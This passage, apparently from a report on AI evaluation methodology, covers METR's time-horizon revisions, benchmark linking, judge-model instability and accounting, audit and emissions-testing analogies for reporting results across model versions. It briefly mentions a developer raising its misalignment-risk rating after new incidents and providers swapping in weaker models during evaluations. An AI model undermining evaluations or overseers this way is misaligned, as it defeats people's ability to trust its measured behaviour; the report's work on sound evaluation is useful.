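4. A new version scores 73% on the new benchmark, one point above its difficulty, so its ability is 3.

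The new version is thus two points above the old one, though they were never run on the same benchmark. But this estimate depends on the new benchmark's slope. If the slope were 2 instead of 1, the same 73% would put the new version at only 2.5, and the middle version's score of 50% fits either slope. Running the old version on the new benchmark could show which slope is right, since it should score 27% if the slope is 1 and 12% if the slope is 2. In practice, an index needs many overlapping results, preferably from versions that score well away from 0% and 100%, because large differences in ability barely change scores near those limits.

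Because Epoch AI estimates all model scores together, a new result can slightly change the scores of older versions. Epoch AI put OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and at 142.7 in a later table.

The formula assumes that a single number can describe a version's ability, although the GPT-4o snapshots differed much more on some tests than on others. The index also doesn't measure whether a version is good enough for a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

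### METR's new tasks and software in January 2026

METR (2026) replaced its original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1 on January 29, 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of these. It also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK's AI Security Institute.

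These are some of the versions that METR tested again, with their 50% horizons in minutes:

| Version | Old edition | New edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes in the old edition to 5 hours 20 minutes in the new one, although the model itself had not changed. The difference is small relative to the uncertainty, since the new 95% interval runs from 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. Comparisons between model versions changed more. The November snapshot of GPT-4 had a horizon 57% longer than the March snapshot in the old edition, but the two are practically equal in the new one. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1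 times as long as GPT-5's in the old edition and is 1.5 times as long in the new one.

A reader could make a worse mistake by comparing GPT-5's figure from the old edition with Opus 4.5's from the new one, which gives a factor of 2.3 that neither edition supports. This is easy to do because, in August 2026, the Q&A on METR's page still gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, close to its value in the old edition.

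METR ran several models on both the old and new software to see how much the move had affected the results. For o3, it has a horizon for every combination of tasks and software:

| o3's horizon in minutes | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's horizon under both kinds of software. Changing the software lowered its horizon on the old tasks but made almost no difference on the new ones. On the old tasks, two of five models (GPT-4o and o3) did significantly better under Vivaria. METR concluded that the changes between editions came mostly from the tasks and from chance variation between runs, and relatively little from the software. METR could not have separated these effects without its bridge runs, which were unusually thorough.

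METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 versions that had them in the old edition. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and some had been so far behind the best models that they were unlikely to affect the trend. METR tested two versions, GPT-4-32k-0314 and o1-preview, on the new tasks with the old software before their provider retired them. A publisher that wants to restate its results after changing the tasks needs access to the old models.

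To draw a trend from 2019, METR joined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new estimates for later models, much as statistical agencies chain-link a price index. The doubling time was about 196 days with either edition of the task suite, but the two trend lines share their three earliest points, which makes agreement more likely. For models released since 2023, where METR had estimates from both editions, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It considers the new suite better and accepts that the suite measures a slightly different quantity.

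### The correction of March 2026

On March 3, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalized large values of β and so made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, this pushed the point where the curve crosses 50% towards longer tasks. Effectively removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR, and affected older models less.

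The January figure of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 predates this correction. A full 20% cut would bring it to 256 minutes, below the old edition's 289. Comparing 256 with 289 would be unfair, because the 289 figure contained the same mistake.

The correction was much easier to apply to past results than the new tasks had been, because new tasks always require new tests. METR had kept the passes and failures from every attempt, so it could recalculate the horizons without rerunning any model, and it published a comparison for all of them. A publisher that stores detailed results can correct its analysis even after a provider has retired a model.

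METR also tried other reasonable analyses of the same data. These mostly lowered recent models' 50% horizons, by up to 35% when METR changed the shape of the fitted curve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. This happened because failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% later. An update that only stopped a model from making careless mistakes could therefore reduce its measured horizon.

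A few tasks can also have a large effect on the result. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop comes mainly from five research-engineering tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty and accounts for it in its published intervals, which often extend a factor of two in either direction.

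### Trends and individual horizons

Outside analysts have found the trend more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But accounting for people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

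An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged, so this result makes sense. Changing the tasks can still alter the trend. METR's January edition shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about 20%, because it lowered the old GPT-4 horizons and raised the recent ones. ErnestScribbler also notes that the doubling time could change if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which outsiders can't check without more data.

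Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples on METR's scale are equal steps in difficulty. He recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using the data to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI relates to the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between about two and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. A version whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. His method also made better predictions on held-out data.

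For someone deciding whether to retest a product after an update, a doubled horizon could therefore reflect a small improvement or a large one, depending on the old version's horizon.

### METR's longer tasks in November 2026

METR's January suite soon became too easy. In May, METR added results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had no task longer than 30 hours, so METR had little data on where the strongest models' success-rate curves crossed 50%. The label "early" is useful because the AI Security Institute reported results for two checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

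METR published its next update on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

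*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. A working week is far beyond the 16-hour limit of the January suite, so METR would have needed new tasks to establish this. The apparent speed-up, from about four months to 3.6, is only 10%. METR's previous change of tasks shifted the measured doubling time by about twice as much, so the new figure is weak evidence that progress has accelerated.

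A trend also depends on which versions are included. METR does not try to test every important release, and in August its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. In a review published on November 5, METR used internal data to estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's benchmark index. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7.

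METR attributed its higher figure to including new models that Anthropic had not yet released. The difference is well within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and outsiders can't check the calculation because Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published report. Still, a trend through released versions measures something different from a trend through everything a company has trained, so an author has to specify which one a figure describes.

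### New editions at ARC Prize and Artificial Analysis

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark in its series, in March 2026. In the original version of its paper on the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best AI score, 0.37%. ARC Prize rescored the results for a revised version in April, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. The revision changed which model came first, but both scores are close to zero, so the conclusion that models were very poor at the test still held.

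The company Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. It introduced version 4.3 of the index on September 7, four days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 61 on the previous edition and 53 on the new one. Because Artificial Analysis rescored Astra for version 4.3, readers could compare it with the other models in the new table, where it tied for first with Claude Fable 5.1.

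Old scores that people have already quoted can mislead readers. Suppose another model scores 57 on the new edition, where Astra scores 53. A reader who remembers Astra's 61 from the old edition will think the other model is four points worse, when it is four points better.

Subtracting eight from every old score wouldn't solve the problem, because a new edition may not affect all models equally. In METR's January results, the same change of suite cut one version's horizon by 57% and raised another's by 55%. A publisher can estimate the typical effect of a new edition by retesting a few models, but it has to retest each model whose exact position matters or recalculate its score.

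### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

On September 3, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context (the material it can draw on at each step). The test, date, and model name were the same for both scores, and the 37-point difference appeared when ARC Prize changed the harness.

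ARC Prize uses the same Standard harness for models from every provider, so it treats the Standard result as the like-for-like figure. That result is the right choice for a chart that compares companies. The Provider Adapter result is better evidence of what Astra can do with software designed for it, so it is more useful for assessing Astra's maximum capability. Both results are correct, but anyone who plots 62.7% for one version and a provider-specific score for its successor will mistake a change of harness for progress.

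Other settings can differ too. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it reported that the model scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and compared it with Fable at its maximum setting. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which a fallback model was used.

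The missing tasks probably don't explain the gap. Nine tasks are about 7% of 122, so Fable would have had to score roughly 75 points higher on them than on the rest to gain 5.5 points overall. That is possible only if it averaged about 25% or less on the other 113. Readers can check this because the number of excluded tasks is public, but they can't work out the effect of the reasoning settings in a similar way.

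### When another model does the grading

Many benchmarks use a language model as the judge. It reads two answers to a question and picks the better one, or it scores a single answer out of ten. The judge also has versions, so an update to it can change the scores of models that have not changed. The usual precaution is to pin the judge to one version and set its temperature to zero.

Ayyagari (2026), who works at Google, tested how well this works in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. The study collected one set of answers from ten models, and four judges each graded that set ten times on three widely used benchmarks. Because the answers were fixed, any difference between runs had to come from the judge or the system serving it.

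The main measure was the flip rate, the share of pairs of runs in which the judge gave different verdicts on the same item. For example, if a judge prefers one answer in nine of ten runs and the other answer in one, nine of the 45 possible pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 20%. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, where judges compare each answer with one from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the average flip rate was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

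Most of the noise in Gemini's judgments cancelled out over hundreds of questions. Its top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs, though some adjacent models in the middle of the ranking swapped places. Changing the version of the judge had a larger effect on the order. When Ayyagari replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, about five of the 45 pairs of models switched order on Arena-Hard. Replacing Gemini with either Sonnet judge reversed about 8 to 13 pairs.

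Chance may account for some of the five reversals in the Sonnet comparison, because both Sonnet judges were noisy. Each judge's top-three or top-five set changed between roughly half of the pairs of runs. A length limit had also cut off some of the models' answers, which affects the Arena-Hard comparisons. The study is good evidence that pinning doesn't remove all the noise and reasonable evidence that a new judge version can reorder a ranking, but it doesn't precisely estimate how much of the reordering comes from the version itself.

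It also shows how hard it is to pin a judge model to one version. Ayyagari called the judges in the main experiment by alias rather than by dated snapshot, and relied on the version reported by Google's cloud platform. The reported version stayed constant throughout, but if the platform had changed the model without changing that version, the experiment would have counted the change as noise.

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge, published intervals for the flip rate, and results from more than one judge. Using more than one judge may matter most. Of 15 head-to-head results that Ayyagari predicted, 12 held in every run with Gemini, but only eight held with every judge that graded them.

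A simpler step is to put the judge's version in the name of the score. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this for a measure of how well models turn ordinary questions into database queries, labeling its main results "ROSE" with the subscript "o3-2504", for the April 2025 version of OpenAI's o3. The label is informative because the choice of judge matters. On 585 examples graded by experts, agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 80% for o3, 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% for DeepSeek-R1.

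Evaluators who keep the original answers can have a new judge regrade them, even after providers have retired the models that wrote them, but a bridge run also requires the old judge. Ayyagari had also planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the platform retired the older one during the study.

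## What financial reporting and official statistics offer

When METR and ARC Prize changed their tests or methods, each decided for itself what to do about its old results. Accountants and statisticians regularly face the same decision and have written rules for it. Companies buy and close businesses between financial reports, and households change what they buy while statistical agencies measure prices.

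### Periodic reports and prompt notices

A company listed in the United States files an annual report, Form 10-K, and three quarterly reports, Form 10-Q. The quarterly report is due 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends, depending on the type of company, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Semi-Annual Reporting for Public Companies* (2026). Between reports, the company files Form 8-K after certain events, such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or a finding that investors should no longer rely on earlier accounts. The deadline for most of these events is four business days.

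Companies publish periodic reports even when managers think nothing important has happened, and they issue notices of important events without waiting for the next report. Anthropic's policy broadly includes both, but it lets the company wait until the next Risk Report to disclose a failed safeguard.

An AI equivalent of Form 8-K would need a longer list of events. A developer might have to give notice within four days of moving an alias to a different model version, discovering that a safeguard had been off, or finding a mistake in a system card. The notice in which a company tells investors to stop relying on its earlier accounts is an especially useful model. ARC Prize did something similar when it added a warning to its article on the o3 preview, as did OpenAI when it told customers to rerun their image evaluations.

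Accountants also disagree about how often companies should report. In May 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, argued that rigid rules had stopped companies and investors from choosing the frequency that suited them, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). Critics of quarterly reporting also say it encourages short-term thinking and costs too much, as the law firm Cadwalader's *Revisiting Public Disclosure Frequency* (2025) explains.

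*SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that three groups representing advisers and investment professionals replied that half-yearly reports would widen information gaps and raise costs. In late November, when the rule was still a proposal, *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026) argued that the SEC had overstated the benefits and understated the harms.

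Anthropic made a similar trade-off when it gave up its three-month testing interval to allow more thorough work. If periodic reports become rarer, more information has to come from prompt notices. *Navigating The SEC's Potential Shift To Semi-Annual Reporting* (2025), by the law firm Jones Day, lists more frequent 8-Ks as one way companies might fill a six-month gap between reports.

Even quarterly reports on AI would leave large gaps. A report on the quarter ending September 30, 2026, filed 40 days later, would have appeared on November 9 and would not have covered GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released in October.

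### Changed policies, changed estimates and errors

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes accounting rules for much of the world outside the United States. Its rules on changes to figures are in the IASB's *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements*, known as IAS 8. They separate three kinds of change:

| Change | Accounting example | Treatment of earlier figures | Possible AI equivalent |
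|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A new basis for measuring property | The company recalculates them as if the new policy had always applied | An index publisher adopts a new set of tasks |
| Estimate | A new view of how long a machine will last | The company leaves them alone and applies the change from now on | A developer raises a risk rating after new incidents |
| Error | An arithmetical mistake, an overlooked fact or fraud | The company corrects them | A publisher finds a fault in its scoring code |

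A company may change an accounting policy only if a standard requires it or if the new policy gives reliable and more relevant information. When the change is voluntary, the company must explain its reasons and, as far as practicable, show the adjustment to each affected line in each period. Under the same rule, an AI developer that switched to a new harness for its latest release would have to justify the switch and show how it affected the scores of earlier versions. That would make it harder to pick whichever harness gives the new model the best scores.

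Under IAS 8, a company makes an error when it misuses, or fails to use, reliable information that was available at the time and that it could reasonably have been expected to obtain. If new information emerges later, the company makes a new estimate rather than correcting an error, and the old figure stands as a fair judgement on the evidence available then.

Anthropic's higher rating of misalignment risk in August 2026 looks like a changed estimate, because it followed new incidents. Its revised verdict on weapons classifiers that month looks more like a corrected error, because the gap in coverage already existed when the February report came out. Missing the gap would count as an error if Anthropic could reasonably have been expected to find it by then.

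None of the three rows covers a real change in the model. Such a change is a result, like a fall in sales, and the earlier figures stay as they are. The 2023 study of GPT-4 includes both kinds of change in score. The March version's score on prime numbers fell between editions of the study because the researchers changed the questions, whereas the June version scored lower than the March version because OpenAI had changed the model.

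Some accounting rules fit AI results badly. IAS 8 treats a new measurement technique as a changed estimate, and does the same when a change is hard to classify. A publisher that followed this rule would probably leave old scores unchanged after replacing its judge model with a newer version. But Ayyagari's experiment suggests that a new judge version can reorder a ranking, so a table that mixed scores from two judges could mislead. Regrading stored answers takes fairly few resources, which is a good reason to restate old scores instead when a change is hard to classify.

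IAS 8 excuses a company from restating earlier results if it cannot do so after every reasonable effort, for example because nobody collected the necessary data at the time. The company then restates as far back as it can and explains why it stopped there. METR faced a similar limit when providers had retired some of the older models it had evaluated.

The standard also bans hindsight. A company that corrects an old estimate of its staff's sick leave must ignore a severe flu season that came afterwards. In AI evaluation, whether to follow this rule depends on the purpose. If evaluators discover a better way of prompting an old version, they should use it to measure what the version can do, because the ability was probably there all along. But someone judging whether the developer was right to release that version should consider only the methods available at the time of release.

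### What counts as material

A note to the IASB's *International Financial Reporting Standard 8 Operating Segments* (IFRS 8) defines information as material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the accounts' primary users. An item can be material because of its size or its nature, and burying a material item among trivial ones counts as obscuring it. A company may not deliberately leave even a small error in its accounts to make them look a particular way.

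Applying the definition requires knowing who the readers are. Company accounts are mainly for investors and lenders, who want to know roughly the same things. AI results have more varied readers. A rise in harmful replies from 2.0% to 2.2% may not matter to someone choosing a tool for writing advertisements but could matter a great deal to a service for teenagers. A developer that wants to use the accounting test therefore has to name the decisions it has in mind, such as a hospital's choice of model or a regulator's view of a safety case.

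A fixed percentage threshold would be easier to apply, but it would miss small changes that matter because of their nature. For example, a model that begins to help with one kind of weapon might still answer 99.9% of test questions the same way as the previous version.

### Which versions need their own line

A large company may sell insurance, run hotels and build ships. Its total profit tells investors little about any of these, so IFRS 8 requires it to report separately on its larger *segments*. A segment is a part of the business that can earn revenue, has its own financial figures, and has results that top management regularly reviews when it allocates resources. A segment needs its own line if it passes any one of three tests:

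- It has at least 10% of all segments' revenue, including sales to other parts of the company.
- Its profit or loss is at least 10% of the combined profits of the profitable segments or the combined losses of the others, whichever is larger.
- It has at least 10% of all segments' assets.

If the segments a company reports separately bring in less than 75% of its revenue from outside customers, the company reports more segments separately until the total reaches 75%. It combines the rest under "all other segments".

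The same rule could determine which versions an AI developer reports on separately. The share of traffic could replace revenue, and the share of harmful replies could replace profit or loss. Take a hypothetical developer with six versions in use:

| Version | Share of traffic | Rate of harmful replies | Share of all harmful replies | Own line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 1.0% | 37% | Yes, on both tests |
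| 2 | 21% | 1.0% | 17% | Yes, on both tests |
| 3 | 9% | 1.0% | 7% | Yes, to reach 75% of traffic |
| 4 | 9% | 1.0% | 7% | No |
| 5 | 9% | 1.0% | 7% | No |
| 6 | 6% | 5.0% | 24% | Yes, on harmful replies |

Version 6 has little traffic but produces almost a quarter of the harmful replies, so a rule based on traffic alone would have hidden it. Versions 1, 2 and 6 together carry 73% of traffic, so the developer must add one more. Versions 4 and 5 go under "all other versions".

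Under IFRS 8, internal sales also count towards the 10% revenue test. Under a similar rule for AI, a version that only the developer's own staff used could still need its own line. A company may combine segments before applying the tests only if they have similar economic characteristics, products, production, customers, distribution and, where relevant, regulation, and it must explain its judgement. For AI versions, comparable criteria might be the training run, safeguards, users, access channel and applicable law, so a shared name would not be enough to justify combining them.

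A company continues to report a segment separately after it shrinks below 10% if managers think it is still significant. When a segment newly qualifies, the company normally restates earlier periods to show it separately. If a reorganisation changes the segments and the company does not restate earlier periods, it normally reports the current year on both the old and the new basis, which is the accounting equivalent of a bridge run.

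The standard also has a weakness that would affect AI developers. Companies report roughly the divisions whose figures top management reviews, so a developer's executives could avoid publishing separate results by not asking for separate figures. And IFRS 8 suggests that a company with more than ten reportable segments consider whether it is giving too much detail. A developer with many snapshots and settings could quickly exceed ten.

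### Like-for-like figures

Retailers often report like-for-like sales, which compare only the shops that were open in both periods. Suppose a chain sells $100 million of goods one year. The next year its existing shops sell $95 million and its new shops sell $30 million. Total sales have risen by 25%, but like-for-like sales have fallen by 5%.

A total for an AI service can mislead in the same way. Suppose version A handles all traffic in the first quarter and 2.0% of its replies are harmful. In the second quarter, the developer moves 60% of traffic to a new version, B:

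| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | 2.0% on all traffic | 2.2% on 40% of traffic |
| Version B | – | 1.0% on 60% of traffic |
| Pooled rate | 2.0% | 1.48% |

The pooled rate is 0.4 × 2.2% + 0.6 × 1.0% = 1.48%. It has fallen by about a quarter, although A's rate has risen by a tenth. A's higher rate added 0.08 percentage points (0.4 × 0.2) and the move to B removed 0.60 (0.6 × 1.0), for a net fall of 0.52 points.

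Both figures are correct. Someone interested in the total amount of harm wants the pooled rate, because users did receive fewer harmful replies per message. A customer still using A wants the like-for-like rate. If the developer publishes only the pooled rate, that customer will think the service has become safer when it may have become less safe.

The like-for-like rate can also be misleading, because the users who stay with A may differ from those who move. Suppose A gives harmful replies to 1% of ordinary requests and 6% of difficult ones. If 20% of its requests are difficult, its overall rate is 2.0%. If that share rises to 24% because users with ordinary requests have moved to B, the rate rises to 2.2%, even though A responds to each kind of request as before. To find out whether A has changed, the developer also has to test it on a fixed set of prompts in both quarters.

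Retailers choose their own definitions of like-for-like sales, including how to treat a shop that has moved or expanded. Jones Day advises companies to consider whether to tighten the definitions of such measures if formal reports become rarer, to avoid appearing selective. A developer would similarly have to decide whether A still counts as comparable after a new system prompt or a safeguard patch.

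### Linking an old test to a new one

A consumer price index tracks the cost of a basket of goods. When the basket goes out of date, a statistical agency can price the old and new baskets in the same period and join the two series there. Suppose the old basket's index rises from 100 to 110 in a year. The agency then switches to a new basket, whose cost rises by 5% the following year. The chain-linked index is 110 × 1.05 = 115.5, although the agency didn't price either basket over the full two years.

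AI benchmarks go out of date too, and publishers can link them if at least one version has taken both tests. Suppose three versions have these scores:

| Version | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | – |
| B | 75% | 50% |
| C | – | 60% |

Version C never took the old test. There are at least two ways to estimate what it would have scored:

1. Ratio linking follows the price index. On the new test, C scored 60/50 = 1.2 times as high as B. Multiplying B's old score by 1.2 gives 90%.
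2. Log-odds linking uses the odds of success, the number of successes for each failure. On the new test, B's odds are 1 and C's are 1.5, so C's odds are 1.5 times as high. On the old test, B's odds are 3. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 4.5, and 4.5/5.5 is about 82%. (The name comes from the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into addition.)

The results differ because a price can rise without limit but a score can't exceed 100%. If C had scored 70% on the new test, ratio linking would put it at 105% on the old one, while log-odds linking would give 87.5%. Ratio linking also gives a different answer if the publisher counts failures instead of successes. C actually failed 40% of the new test and B failed 50%. Multiplying B's old failure rate of 25% by 40/50 gives 20%, so C's estimated score drops from 90% to 80%. Log-odds linking gives 82% either way.

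This makes log-odds the better scale for percentage scores, but the 82% estimate could still be wrong. The method matches the formula behind Epoch AI's index only if both tests have the same slope. If the new test separated versions twice as sharply as the old one, the estimate would be about 79%.

Both methods assume that C's advantage over B, measured as a ratio or as odds, would be the same on the old test as on the new one. That is plausible if the tests measure the same ability. But if the old test is an exam and the new one is a set of long tasks for agents, C may have improved only by giving up less often, in which case it could still score 75% on the exam. Both tests must also use the same version of B, with the same settings and a comparable harness.

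Any error in B's score affects every later link in the chain. If B answered 100 questions on the new test, the standard error of its score is five percentage points. If its true score was 55% instead of 50%, ratio linking puts C at 82% and log-odds linking at 79%. Publishers can reduce this error by running several versions on both tests. If the versions imply very different links, the tests probably don't measure the same thing.

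### Proposals to audit AI companies like listed companies

The most detailed proposal for adapting a practice from financial reporting is in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which recommends that independent experts with access to confidential information audit the safety and security claims of leading AI developers. It cites earlier work on AI audits, including a framework modelled on financial auditing.

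They compare a system card to a financial statement, which the company prepares and an outsider verifies. They compare a developer's safety and security measures, and its records of computing use, to the internal controls that help keep a company's accounts accurate. They also borrow the distinction between error and fraud, and the practice of stating how much assurance an audit provides.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system and relies heavily on the company's own statements. They roughly estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, the auditor also verifies that the examined model is the one the company has deployed. At the highest, auditors could detect deliberate deception by a determined company, but Brundage and colleagues consider this infeasible today.

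Policymakers would create a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to supervise the auditors. The United States set up that board after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

Brundage and colleagues propose adapting the reporting calendar to the speed of AI development. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture perhaps once or twice a year. A release or serious incident would trigger a further review, much as an event triggers an 8-K. Automated systems would continuously monitor the things that change fastest, such as the behaviour of an API.

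An audit conclusion would also list the conditions it depends on, including the model version, safety settings and deployment route, and would lapse or fall to a lower level if one of them changed materially. They argue that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Financial accounts differ because they describe a closed year, whatever happens next.

Brundage and colleagues reject other parts of the accounting model. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, who may fear losing a client. Enron paid its auditor about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. They want auditors to keep auditing and consulting strictly separate, and they call for urgent research into other ways to pay for audits. They also warn that financial auditors can slip into box-ticking, have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and work to standards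 that often lag behind new practices. The public tends to believe that an audit guarantees more than it does.

They also don't think AI auditors can simply adopt the materiality standard used in financial reporting. They write that there is no consensus on how large a change in capability should prompt a new certification. They recommend that each certification include its own criteria for a material change, which leaves the hardest decision, what counts as material, to individual auditors and companies.

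### Money adds up, but scores do not

A company can add its hotel revenue to its insurance revenue because both are measured in dollars. IFRS 8 requires companies to reconcile their segments' figures with the company total, so a missing segment leaves a gap that the company has to explain. Harmful replies can also be added together, which is why the pooled rate in the earlier example makes sense.

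Capability scores can't be meaningfully added across model versions. If two versions score 60% and 75% on a hacking test, even the average of 67.5% describes neither version. A risk assessor would care most about the stronger version and what the two could do together. Because there is no total to check the scores against, readers can't tell when a developer has left a version out.

A 10% rule could miss a powerful model that a few researchers use inside the company. Such a model could have 0.1% of traffic and no record of harmful replies, yet pose most of the company's risk. IFRS 8 lets managers report a small segment voluntarily, but a rule for AI would have to require a separate line for the most capable version, however few people use it.

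Brundage and colleagues describe a related mistake, in which an auditor examines the best-behaved product and treats it as representative of the company. They also point out that components that are individually safe can be unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help cause harm once a developer connects it to tools and lets it work through a long task. Satisfactory results for each component would therefore not establish that the company is safe.

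Financial auditors also have better records than AI evaluators. They can compare a company's ledger with bank statements and ask its customers what they owe. AI evaluators often depend on the provider for access, and Brundage and colleagues report that providers have updated models partway through an evaluation or switched to weaker versions without notice when their servers were overloaded. Stored prompts, answers and version identifiers would give auditors a record closer to a ledger.

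The accounting rules work partly because companies follow the same ones. An auditor who thinks a company has presented an error as a changed estimate can point to the definition in IAS 8. Brundage and colleagues find no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI, and evaluators nearly always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. If two developers published like-for-like harm rates, each could define "harmful", "version" and "traffic" differently, so the figures might not be comparable even if an auditor confirmed both.

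## What vehicle, aircraft and medical-device approval offer

Accounting rules can help an AI developer present results for many versions, but they don't specify which versions to test. Product regulators have to decide this before a product goes on sale. Car makers put related engines into many models, aircraft makers revise a design for decades, and makers of diagnostic software may retrain it every few months. US regulators have a different procedure for each industry.

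### How emission rules group vehicles

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets carmakers sort their models into groups, test a few for emissions and apply the results to the rest.

Emissions approval for vehicles starts with durability groups, which are sets of vehicles whose emission controls should wear out in a similar way. *Durability group determination*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), requires vehicles in a group to share features such as engine type, fuel, catalyst construction and type of particulate filter. They must also have similar amounts of precious metal in the catalyst relative to engine size, unless the manufacturer uses another method that creates at least as many groups.

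Manufacturers then divide each durability group into test groups. According to the eCFR's *Test group determination*, the vehicles in a test group must have the same number and arrangement of cylinders and normally meet the same standards. Their engine sizes can differ by up to 15% of the largest engine's size or 50 cubic inches (about 0.8 litres), whichever is greater. If the largest engine is 3.0 litres, the smallest can be about 2.2 litres.

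A car's test group does not depend on its model name. Two cars with different names can share a group, and one model sold with two very different engines belongs in two groups. An equivalent rule for AI would group versions by pre-training run, post-training method and safeguards.

A manufacturer only has to notify the EPA in writing beforehand to split a group of vehicles, but it needs the agency's approval to merge two groups. To get that approval, it should provide substantial evidence that all the vehicles have similar emissions, that their parts last equally well, and that the EPA could still track and recall them. It must also certify every vehicle to the strictest standard that applies to any of them. AI developers don't have to provide such evidence when they describe several versions in one system card.

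### Testing the expected worst case

Within each test group, the manufacturer selects the configuration it expects to have the most trouble meeting the exhaust standards. Under the eCFR's *Emission data vehicle selection*, it must consider all the regulated pollutants, all the test procedures and the effect of air conditioning. If that configuration passes, the others in the group should too.

The worst-case vehicle can differ by type of emission, so the manufacturer may have to choose a different one for fuel vapour, based on features such as the size and material of the fuel tank. Under the older Tier 3 standards, the manufacturer also identifies the vehicle likely to emit the most carbon monoxide at 20°F and the one likely to emit the most hydrocarbons, and tests both if they differ. For other requirements, one vehicle per test group is enough, according to the rule's text on Counsel Stack,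 a legal website.

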